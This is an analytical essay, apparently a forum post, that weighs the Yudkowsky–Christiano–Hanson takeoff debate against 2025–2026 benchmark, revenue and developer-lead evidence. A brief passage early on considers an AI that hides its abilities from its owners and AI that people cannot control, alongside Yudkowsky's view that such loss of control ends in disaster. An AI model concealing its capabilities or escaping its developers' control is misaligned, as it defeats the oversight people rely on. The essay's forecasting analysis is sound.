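Some of the argument was about whether people could control AI rather than about takeoff. Yudkowsky imagined several ways in which Christiano's forecast might come true, including one where AI persuaded voters to open their borders and world output doubled in four years. He commented, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He thought that people would not be able to control the AI that came afterwards, and that a few years of rapid growth would not change that.

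Christiano also thought alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, was an unusually serious danger. He called it "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though he thought preparing in advance was more useful if takeoff was fast. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would be alarmed by how things were going when the critical period arrived. Shulman shared his doubts about a sudden leap but, according to Cotra, thought AI was more likely to end in disaster than Christiano did.

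The two questions overlap in Christiano's argument that a slightly weaker AI would already bring its owners huge gains. Yudkowsky replied that this assumes the owners can control it. A company that does not trust its best AI may keep it in the lab, and an AI that hides its abilities will earn its owners less than it could. The weaker system might then exist when Christiano expected but not have the effects he expected.

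## Has AI progress been smooth or has it jumped?

Hanson (2008) argued in *Test Near, Apply Far* that a theory should be shown to work on nearby cases before it is applied to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked in the comments how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that the evidence available before humans might not have been enough. In 2008 neither man had a nearby case on which to test a theory of powerful AI. Several years of measurements of general-purpose AI now exist, and a few of the old forecasts were specific enough to compare with them.

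### What Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out in 2008

On the same day, 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky posted *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which lists ways AI might develop that his theory allowed and ways it ruled out:

| How AI develops | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| Programmers with little insight build an AI that is dumber than they are but much faster. It improves itself to the level of a very smart human, then explodes. | Allowed, a "nightmare scenario" |
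| Programmers push an AI that cannot improve itself smoothly up to average human ability. | Allowed, but unlikely and "a hit against me" |
| Programmers who understand intelligence deeply build an AI that changes itself only in ways they can show to be safe. | Allowed |
| An AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops. | Ruled out |
| Programmers push an AI smoothly past very smart humans and somewhat beyond, with no intelligence explosion. | Ruled out |
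| Many specialised AIs trade skills and grow together, like today's economy but with a shorter doubling time. | Ruled out |

Language models have so far developed much as in the case he said would count against him. He added the condition that such an AI must already use a huge amount of hardware or gain little from more, because otherwise a hundredfold increase in hardware might be enough to set off a sudden takeoff. Developers train their models on the largest computers they can afford, so the condition roughly holds.

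In September 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised much earlier and faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than the part of his theory he is sure of. He now allowed for a "slide", in which AI improves steadily, at a speed his theory does little to predict, before a sudden takeoff. He put the threshold for that takeoff not far above human level, and possibly below it. He was confident only that an AI well above the mathematician John von Neumann's level would be past it.

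On the revised view, smooth progress before the edge is no longer evidence against his theory. That makes it harder to test, but it still rules out an AI that passes the cleverest humans and keeps improving at the same steady pace.

Whether that has happened depends on the task. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She scored them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in making videos. Anthropic's model Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, which she thought was still very clearly out of reach. AI's abilities are too uneven to match any one human level, so neither the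 trajectory Yudkowsky ruled out nor the intelligence explosion has occurred yet.

His prediction in the last row of the table was more accurate. He argued that an AI could hardly do biology research as people do without also being able to learn many other jobs, just as no economy could make toasters and nothing else. The leading systems are indeed general models rather than specialized ones.

### The Olympiad result

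Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Their systems each scored 35 points out of 42, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. The organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI ran its own test of its model on the same problems.

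Yudkowsky therefore won the bet, and a comment under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) reports that Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky had given this outcome a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano 8 per cent, so it only doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 should still favour him by 2 to 1. Turning even odds into 20 to 1 would take four or five independent wins of this size. As Christiano had expected, no AI solved the hardest problem by the deadline, but nobody can score the two against each other on this because Yudkowsky had stated no probability for it.

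Before the result, Christiano wrote that if he lost, his probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30 to 50 per cent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. But he thought a gold medal would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in programs that prove theorems. That reason is weaker than it looked in 2022. Dawn described Google's system as an advanced version of its Gemini chatbot, and chatbots are among the most heavily funded products in AI.

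However, the scores rose gradually from year to year. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six problems and reached the silver standard, although Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that it needed two or three days instead of the four and a half hours allowed. Two systems solved five problems in 2025. In 2026 several had perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved this, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. A gain of one problem a year is about as steady as progress on a six-problem test can be. Christiano was wrong about how soon AI would reach gold, but these scores are not evidence of a sudden leap.

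### A fairly steady index

A combined measure is less vulnerable to the oddities of one contest. The Epoch Capabilities Index blends results from about 40 benchmarks, as Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Epoch AI uses a formula from educational testing to put easy and hard tests on one scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

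Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two assigned scores set the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024, the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among non-reasoning models.

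The arrival of reasoning models put the record in Epoch AI's table of scores about seven months ahead of a pace of 8 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, when the previous record was 130.0. At that pace, the gain would take ten months, but the previous record was already almost three months old. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, overtook o1-mini less than six months later.

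At 8 points a year, a model would have had to beat the previous record by 80 points to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36 points, so it is hardly surprising that this index shows no ten-year jump.

The index also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people choose their trend after the event. Epoch AI's 15-point rate came from an analysis in which the best model was Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Extending that rate about half a year, to early June 2026, gives a score of 161, close to the actual record of 162.5. Extending the 8-point rate from April 2024 to the same date gives only 145. That forecast misses by more than two years of progress at the old rate, although no single model made a large jump.

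Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change of pace was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Two separate straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

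The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

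The forum essay *General capability* raises the more basic objection that ability has no natural unit, so the intervals on the index come from the formula, as they do with IQ. The step from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on such a scale may be useful for forecasting the next score without showing that any underlying ability is growing at a constant rate.

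### Why a smooth trend can look abrupt

One of the biggest changes of the period barely appears in the index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, slightly less than GPT-5 had in August. Yet according to Wiblin, it convinced tens of thousands of programmers that AI agents worked. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October, but two months later he said he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin attributes the change to a lower chance of error at each step, which made it quicker to delegate a well-specified job than to do it oneself.

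Researchers had already argued about this effect under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could barely add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

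Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way a task is scored often creates the jump. If a model gets each step of an answer right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets all *L* steps right with probability *p*^*L*.

| Chance of getting one step right | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
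|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) found that over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When the same kind of arithmetic answers received partial credit, the improvement looked smooth. The paper also showed that a suitably harsh score could make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

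Later work suggests that scoring explains only part of the apparent jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their prediction error rather than their size. On some tests the models did no better than chance until the error fell below a certain value, even under scores that give partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In some cases this made it possible to predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That would give useful warning, but not much time at the current rate of growth in training computation.

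Schaeffer and colleagues were often right that measuring the individual steps can show an ability coming. But a customer who needs the whole job done still experiences a jump, and so does a government facing an AI that can suddenly complete a whole cyberattack. The same data can therefore support both Christiano's view that progress can be forecast and Yudkowsky's view that its consequences arrive suddenly.

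METR tries to measure performance on long tasks directly, using time horizons. An AI model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In the simple model above, a 99 per cent chance of success at each step gives a horizon of 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, the horizon would therefore grow exponentially. Wiblin reports that horizons have grown roughly exponentially, doubling every seven months until the middle of 2024 and about every four months since.

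The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, used a large share of developers' computing budgets. METR's test can no longer confirm or refute this because the best models now complete many tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, and METR does not have enough harder ones. The test also could not reliably detect a sudden jump beyond that length.

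Wiblin lists four other reasons for caution:

- The tasks are cleanly specified work in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI is unusually good at.
- Programming is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the companies' staff do.
- The people who set the comparison times had never seen the code before. Someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time.
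- Employers usually need much more than 50 per cent reliability.

The size of the reliability problem depends on how mistakes are distributed. If mistakes were independent, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. In practice, according to METR's rule of thumb, a model always succeeds at about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. More attempts therefore help only with the middle third.

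The most abrupt recent result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent at the beginning of September. (With software that included features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The lower figure is the one to compare with the earlier results, because it comes from the foundation's standard set-up.)

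On the raw scale, models gained 30 points in the first four months and another 32 in the next six weeks, which looks like a sharp acceleration. But if the score is treated as a success rate and converted to odds, as in Epoch AI's formula, the odds roughly tripled every month in both periods, rising 86-fold in the first and about fourfold in the second.

Three results from two companies' models are too few to establish a law. In March, nobody had publicly predicted that tripling rate, so this is the kind of smoothness in hindsight that Yudkowsky distrusts. People could have foreseen the general pattern, which is that once scores on such a test begin to rise, most of the rise may take only months.

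### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index. On it, the company's models had improved steadily for two years until Mythos, in spring 2026, made roughly six months' worth of progress in three months. Two months later, Mythos's successor seemed to be back on the old trend. In July, Wiblin thought the most likely explanation was size, since Mythos was rumoured to be about five times as large as Anthropic's previous best models. He expected a similar jump each time a company trained a much larger model, with progress at the old rate in between. But he was working from two data points and said that another acceleration would be a big deal.

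Evidence that progress had sped up arrived in November, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking at internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend.

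The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to the same article. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details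 could help other developers go faster.

Even taken at face value, a doubled rate of progress over one year puts Anthropic about a year ahead of its old trend, without a large jump at any point. Christiano expected this pattern as AI began to help with research, and Yudkowsky's slide allows for it too. The trend the public sees, though, depends on what companies release. If a laboratory holds back several models and then releases the last one, its steady progress can look like a leap. A laboratory can also keep a real leap hidden for months.

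### Is the economy following Christiano's forecast?

World output is still growing at about 3 per cent a year. The four-year doubling that Christiano predicted has not begun, but neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI at its present level to have changed output much.

Revenue growth at the leading AI companies has sped up. Their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). In July Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined revenue of over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. That would be less than 0.2 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

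Growth at this pace might seem to confirm a slow takeoff, but it exceeds the roughly 3.2-fold a year at which takeoff becomes fast in Christiano's own simple model. Suppose AI output equals AI revenue and starts from $200 billion at the end of 2026:

| Yearly growth in AI output | First year in which world output doubles begins in | Growth in world output over the four years before | Christiano's test |
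|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | early 2029 | 1.3-fold | failed |
| 4.7-fold | mid-2030 | 1.5-fold | failed |
| Threefold | late 2032 | 2.2-fold | passed |

These dates are calculations rather than forecasts. Growth of eightfold a year is very unlikely to last that long, because the industry's stock of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20 per cent a year. Wiblin reports that the rent for an older Nvidia chip has risen by half since December 2025, which suggests that supply is already tight. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of output because, as Todd notes, competition tends to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. But the table does show that for Christiano's forecast to hold, AI's growth has to slow to around threefold a year while AI is still a small part of the economy, and then continue.

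Most firms have been slower to change. The share of American firms using AI, as measured by one Census Bureau question, rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

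AI's weakness at messy work probably explains part of this. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-defined professional tasks, graders now prefer a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time, though the graders are themselves AI models. AI does much worse when it has to run something. Wiblin describes a real café in Stockholm managed by an AI. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. After two months, $16,000 of the original $18,000 was gone. On a new test that imitates a month of office work, Fable met every requirement in only about 3 per cent of tasks.

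Christiano offered a bet that would test his view before the end. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25 per cent chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10 per cent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. That is a fairly modest probability for someone who made the gradualist case, though he said he would go higher without the deadline.

### Which results count for either side?

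Yudkowsky and Christiano both predicted slow growth in world output at this stage, so it doesn't favor either view. Sudden gains on single tests also do little to show who was right. Yudkowsky expected such gains, but Christiano never claimed that scores on every benchmark would rise smoothly, and he made an explicit exception for neglected problems.

The steady rise of broad measures favours Christiano's view over the one Yudkowsky held in 2008, when he thought such a rise unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's 2021 view, which allowed for it. Spending also favours Christiano, since the two had agreed that a single AI project costing more than $50 billion would be slight evidence for Christiano's view. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in 2026 at around $600 billion, most of it from a handful of companies. If a company's data centres count as one project, at least one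 such project has almost certainly cost more than $50 billion.

The Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, and AI has generally reached difficult milestones sooner than careful forecasters expected, which also supports him. Cotra found in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted in January, though she had already expected faster progress than many of her colleagues did. But reaching milestones early is stronger evidence for short timelines than for a sudden takeoff.

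## Has one developer pulled ahead of the rest?

A steady rise in the best score could come from one company setting every record while its rivals fall years behind, or from ten companies taking turns. By 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had each described a scenario specific enough to check.

### Two scenarios from 2008

In December 2008, Yudkowsky ruled out a path with many specialised AIs. He thought Hanson considered this path the most likely, but warned that he might have misunderstood it. Each AI would be at least as good as a human expert in its own field, but none would be more competent overall than one person. The AIs would trade knowledge and skills widely. No single AI could cause an explosion of growth, but together with their owners and the rest of the economy they would, and suppliers and trading partners everywhere would share the gains.

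Yudkowsky expected a small team to build one general system that would improve itself. He thought the improvements would stay within that system, because AIs of different designs could hardly share what they had learned.

| Forecast | Whose | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI is a specialist | Hanson's | Wrong |
| No AI is more competent overall than one person | Hanson's | Unclear, because AI's abilities are so uneven |
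| Knowledge spreads between projects | Hanson's | Right, though rivals copy more than they trade |
| Suppliers share the gains | Hanson's | Right, above all for Nvidia |
| One system can learn many different jobs | Yudkowsky's | Right |
| A small team can build it | Yudkowsky's | Wrong so far |
| Improvements stay inside one project | Yudkowsky's | Mostly wrong so far |

A few large firms each build a general model and copy one another's methods, which matches neither scenario. Yudkowsky was right that the systems would be general, though Hanson was closer in expecting several developers to borrow from one another.

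Yudkowsky wrote that improvements would stay within the project that made them if AI projects kept using incompatible designs, as they did in 2008, and that anyone who expected this to change would have to argue for it. It did change, since the leading developers now build on the transformer. He was right that one AI cannot easily plug in what another has learned, but developers get around this by training one model on text written by another. He had also noticed that when computing is cheap, it is easier to share data and let each system do its own learning. He took this as a reason to expect little sharing, but shared data can transfer a great deal of what a model has learned.

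He also thought that people would lose out even if he was wrong and many AIs improved together, because nobody can upgrade a human brain with the new methods. Humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". Competition between AI developers therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone else keeps up.

### Who has held the record?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, most recently in June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

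Those figures count models, which makes the competition between companies look closer than it was. OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models. In the other nine, the lead passed between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Going by release dates, OpenAI held the record for about 80 per cent of the period, including three runs of six to seven months. Claude Fable 5 ended the last of these runs by scoring one point higher. ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first time in the lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

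OpenAI held the lead for long periods, but by small margins. Just before Google ended OpenAI's seven-month run in November 2025, OpenAI was 3.4 points ahead of the best rival model, or about three months of progress at 14 points a year. Some changes of leader also involved gaps too small to mean much. For example, Epoch AI's margins of error for Claude Fable 5 and the OpenAI model it displaced overlap almost completely.

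At the beginning of August 2026, eight developers had released models within nine points of the record:

| Developer | Best released model | Score | When the record first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | March 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | December 2025 |
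| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | December 2025 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | December 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | December 2025 |

No company had pulled out of reach of the others, though two were clearly in front. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that American companies had developed every record-holding model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

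### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download and run, show how quickly an ability spreads beyond the companies that first had it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

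The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older record-holder if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When it required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. At 14 points a year, eight points also take nearly seven months to gain, so I would treat four months as the low end.

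Even six or seven months may be too short an estimate of how far open models lag. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the open models less well than their developers would.

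On particular skills, open-weight models mostly trail the best closed models by four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 figure of 6–7 months for cybersecurity and a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards.

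News reports can make the gap between developers look smaller than it is. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model, Kimi K3, that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. This was a good result for Moonshot, but Kimi K3 was still behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index, where it matched a level the record had passed about four and a half months earlier. The index measures general capability, so it is weak evidence about whether Amodei was right about cyberattacks.

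### Why rivals keep up

Leaks and shared standards were two of Hanson's reasons for expecting winners to gain only a modest lead, and both have mattered. Because developers use the same basic network design, a method that works for one will often work for another. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho describes how methods spread when researchers gossip, change employers, and reconstruct a rival's work from public information. Laboratories will also put far more effort into a method once somebody has shown that it works.

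Reasoning models are the best recent example of a rival catching up quickly. Four months after OpenAI released the first two, DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than both and three points below the full version of o1. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI used for o1, though their figure for o1 is speculative. In an earlier example from biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information.

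Developers can also train a model on the output of a rival's model, which people in the field loosely call distillation. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on R1's output, the model scored 73 per cent on the questions of a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 80 per cent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 per cent, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of training on Claude's output.

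Ho doubts that any of this is enough to put a much poorer company in the lead. He guesses that distillation could make up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing power, but not a tenfold one. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The leaders can also copy the followers, because they read what the followers publish.

A rough calculation shows how such companies can still stay only months behind. At the recent growth rate of 10.7-fold a year in effective compute, a tenfold disadvantage in compute amounts to a lag of a little under 12 months. If distillation makes up for a factor of three, the lag falls to about six months, which is close to the measured lags. The agreement may be partly luck, because the tenfold figure is for whole computing budgets and the growth rate is for the largest training runs. A follower can stay this close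 with fewer resources because it only has to reach the level the leader was at half a year ago, which keeps getting cheaper.

### What favours a few large firms

Reaching the front is much more expensive than following. The leading laboratories will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and contain millions of chips. According to Ho, AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, so the richest can also test the most ideas. Some ideas, including the transformer, save more computation in larger training runs. Export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to buy the best chips, and Ho thinks they are unlikely to close much of the gap in the next two or three years.

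But computing power alone has not determined how developers rank. Google controls more of it than anyone else, according to an April 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Four months later, its best released model scored below those of Moonshot and Alibaba, though the margins of error overlap and Google may have had a better model it had not released.

A leader can slow its followers by withholding its best models, since they cannot train on the output of models they cannot use. It can also give chosen customers a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to fix their products before its public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a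 half times the monthly record before Mythos. Anthropic's partners used their early access for repairs, but it would have given the same advantage to somebody planning attacks.

That episode is also strong evidence against the idea that one project is pulling far ahead of the rest, because two rival companies made an unusually large advance in the same month. AISI says that two models tested in April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen.

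Nobody can make this comparison for models that developers haven't released. If a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a competitor that appears four months behind is really seven months behind, unless it also has a better unreleased model. METR's visit to Anthropic gave outsiders some idea of what one company had not released, but they would need similar access to two companies to compare them.

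### When four months is a long time

How much a lag of four months matters depends on how fast ability is doubling. At the recent rate for time horizons that Wiblin reports, a four-month lead is worth a factor of two. Suppose the follower's model can manage tasks that take a person 12 hours:

| Time for ability to double | Value of a four-month lead | Tasks the leader's model can manage |
|---|---|---|
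| 4 months | 2 times | 24 hours |
| 2 months | 4 times | 48 hours |
| 1 month | 16 times | 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks |

If ability doubled every month, followers would have to cut their lag to one month to keep the leader's advantage down to a factor of two. That would be difficult. Ho points out that even if a company understood a new method the day a rival released it, a new training run might take three months, during which the leader would improve eightfold. But a leader whose models improve every month cannot be waiting three months for each training run, and followers might speed up their own training by the same means.

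GPT-4 was the opposite case. It kept OpenAI ahead for a year, far longer than four months, but progress was slow enough that rivals caught up without OpenAI gaining anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody knows whether a sixteenfold difference in time horizon would give it one.

The measured lags also count back to when the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If both improve by 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is a lag of nearly seven months by either measure. If the follower improves at half that rate, it needs almost 14 months to reach today's record, and by then the leader will have gained another 16 points.

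### What would show that the lead was becoming local?

The most direct sign that one developer has pulled ahead would be a lag that grows on many kinds of test at once. The evidence so far is mixed: Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell. A second sign would be an important method that well-funded rivals cannot reproduce within a year, but they took only months to reproduce reasoning models.

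One company could also pull ahead if AI began to speed up its research much more than its rivals'. Ho thinks the leaders' gains from using their own models are "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" at present, but he expects that to change within a few years. A company with such an advantage might earn more by keeping its best model for its own research than by selling it. Its scores on the public index could then stay level with everyone else's while its real lead grew. To measure that lead, outside evaluators would have to compare unreleased models, and the pace of research, at several companies at the same time.

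## Can AI research feed on itself strongly enough to cause a sudden takeoff?

Whether AI can speed up a developer's research enough to leave everyone else behind depends on how much more research better AI can do and how much harder each further improvement is to find. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had no figures for either. Yudkowsky used equations to model an AI that rewrites itself and concluded that it should either soon stop improving or improve explosively, because only an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns would let it grow at a moderate pace. Economists have since combined the two factors into a single number, which researchers have begun to estimate.

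### What *r* measures

The returns to software research, *r*, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose a field has put in 10,000 researcher-years so far. If another 10,000 would double the software's efficiency, *r* is 1. If they would quadruple it, *r* is 2, and if they would raise it only 1.6-fold, *r* is about 0.7.

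Call the software's efficiency *A* and the cumulative effort *R*. Then *A* varies as *R*^*r*, which means that *R* varies as *A*^(1/*r*). Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to *A*. The percentage growth of *R* is therefore proportional to *A*/*R*, or *A*^(1 − 1/*r*). Since *A* always grows *r* times as fast as *R* in percentage terms, the same holds for the software:

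growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

When *r* is above 1 the exponent is positive and each improvement speeds up the next. When it is below 1, each improvement slows the next one down. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the formula gives:

| *r* | First three doublings | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
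| 0.7 | 12, 16 and 22 months | 53 years |

With *r* at 2, efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months, a result nobody takes literally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that keeps accelerating without new hardware. They stress that it requires only ordinary improvements that each speed up the next, not a discontinuous jump in ability.

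### Between flat and explosive

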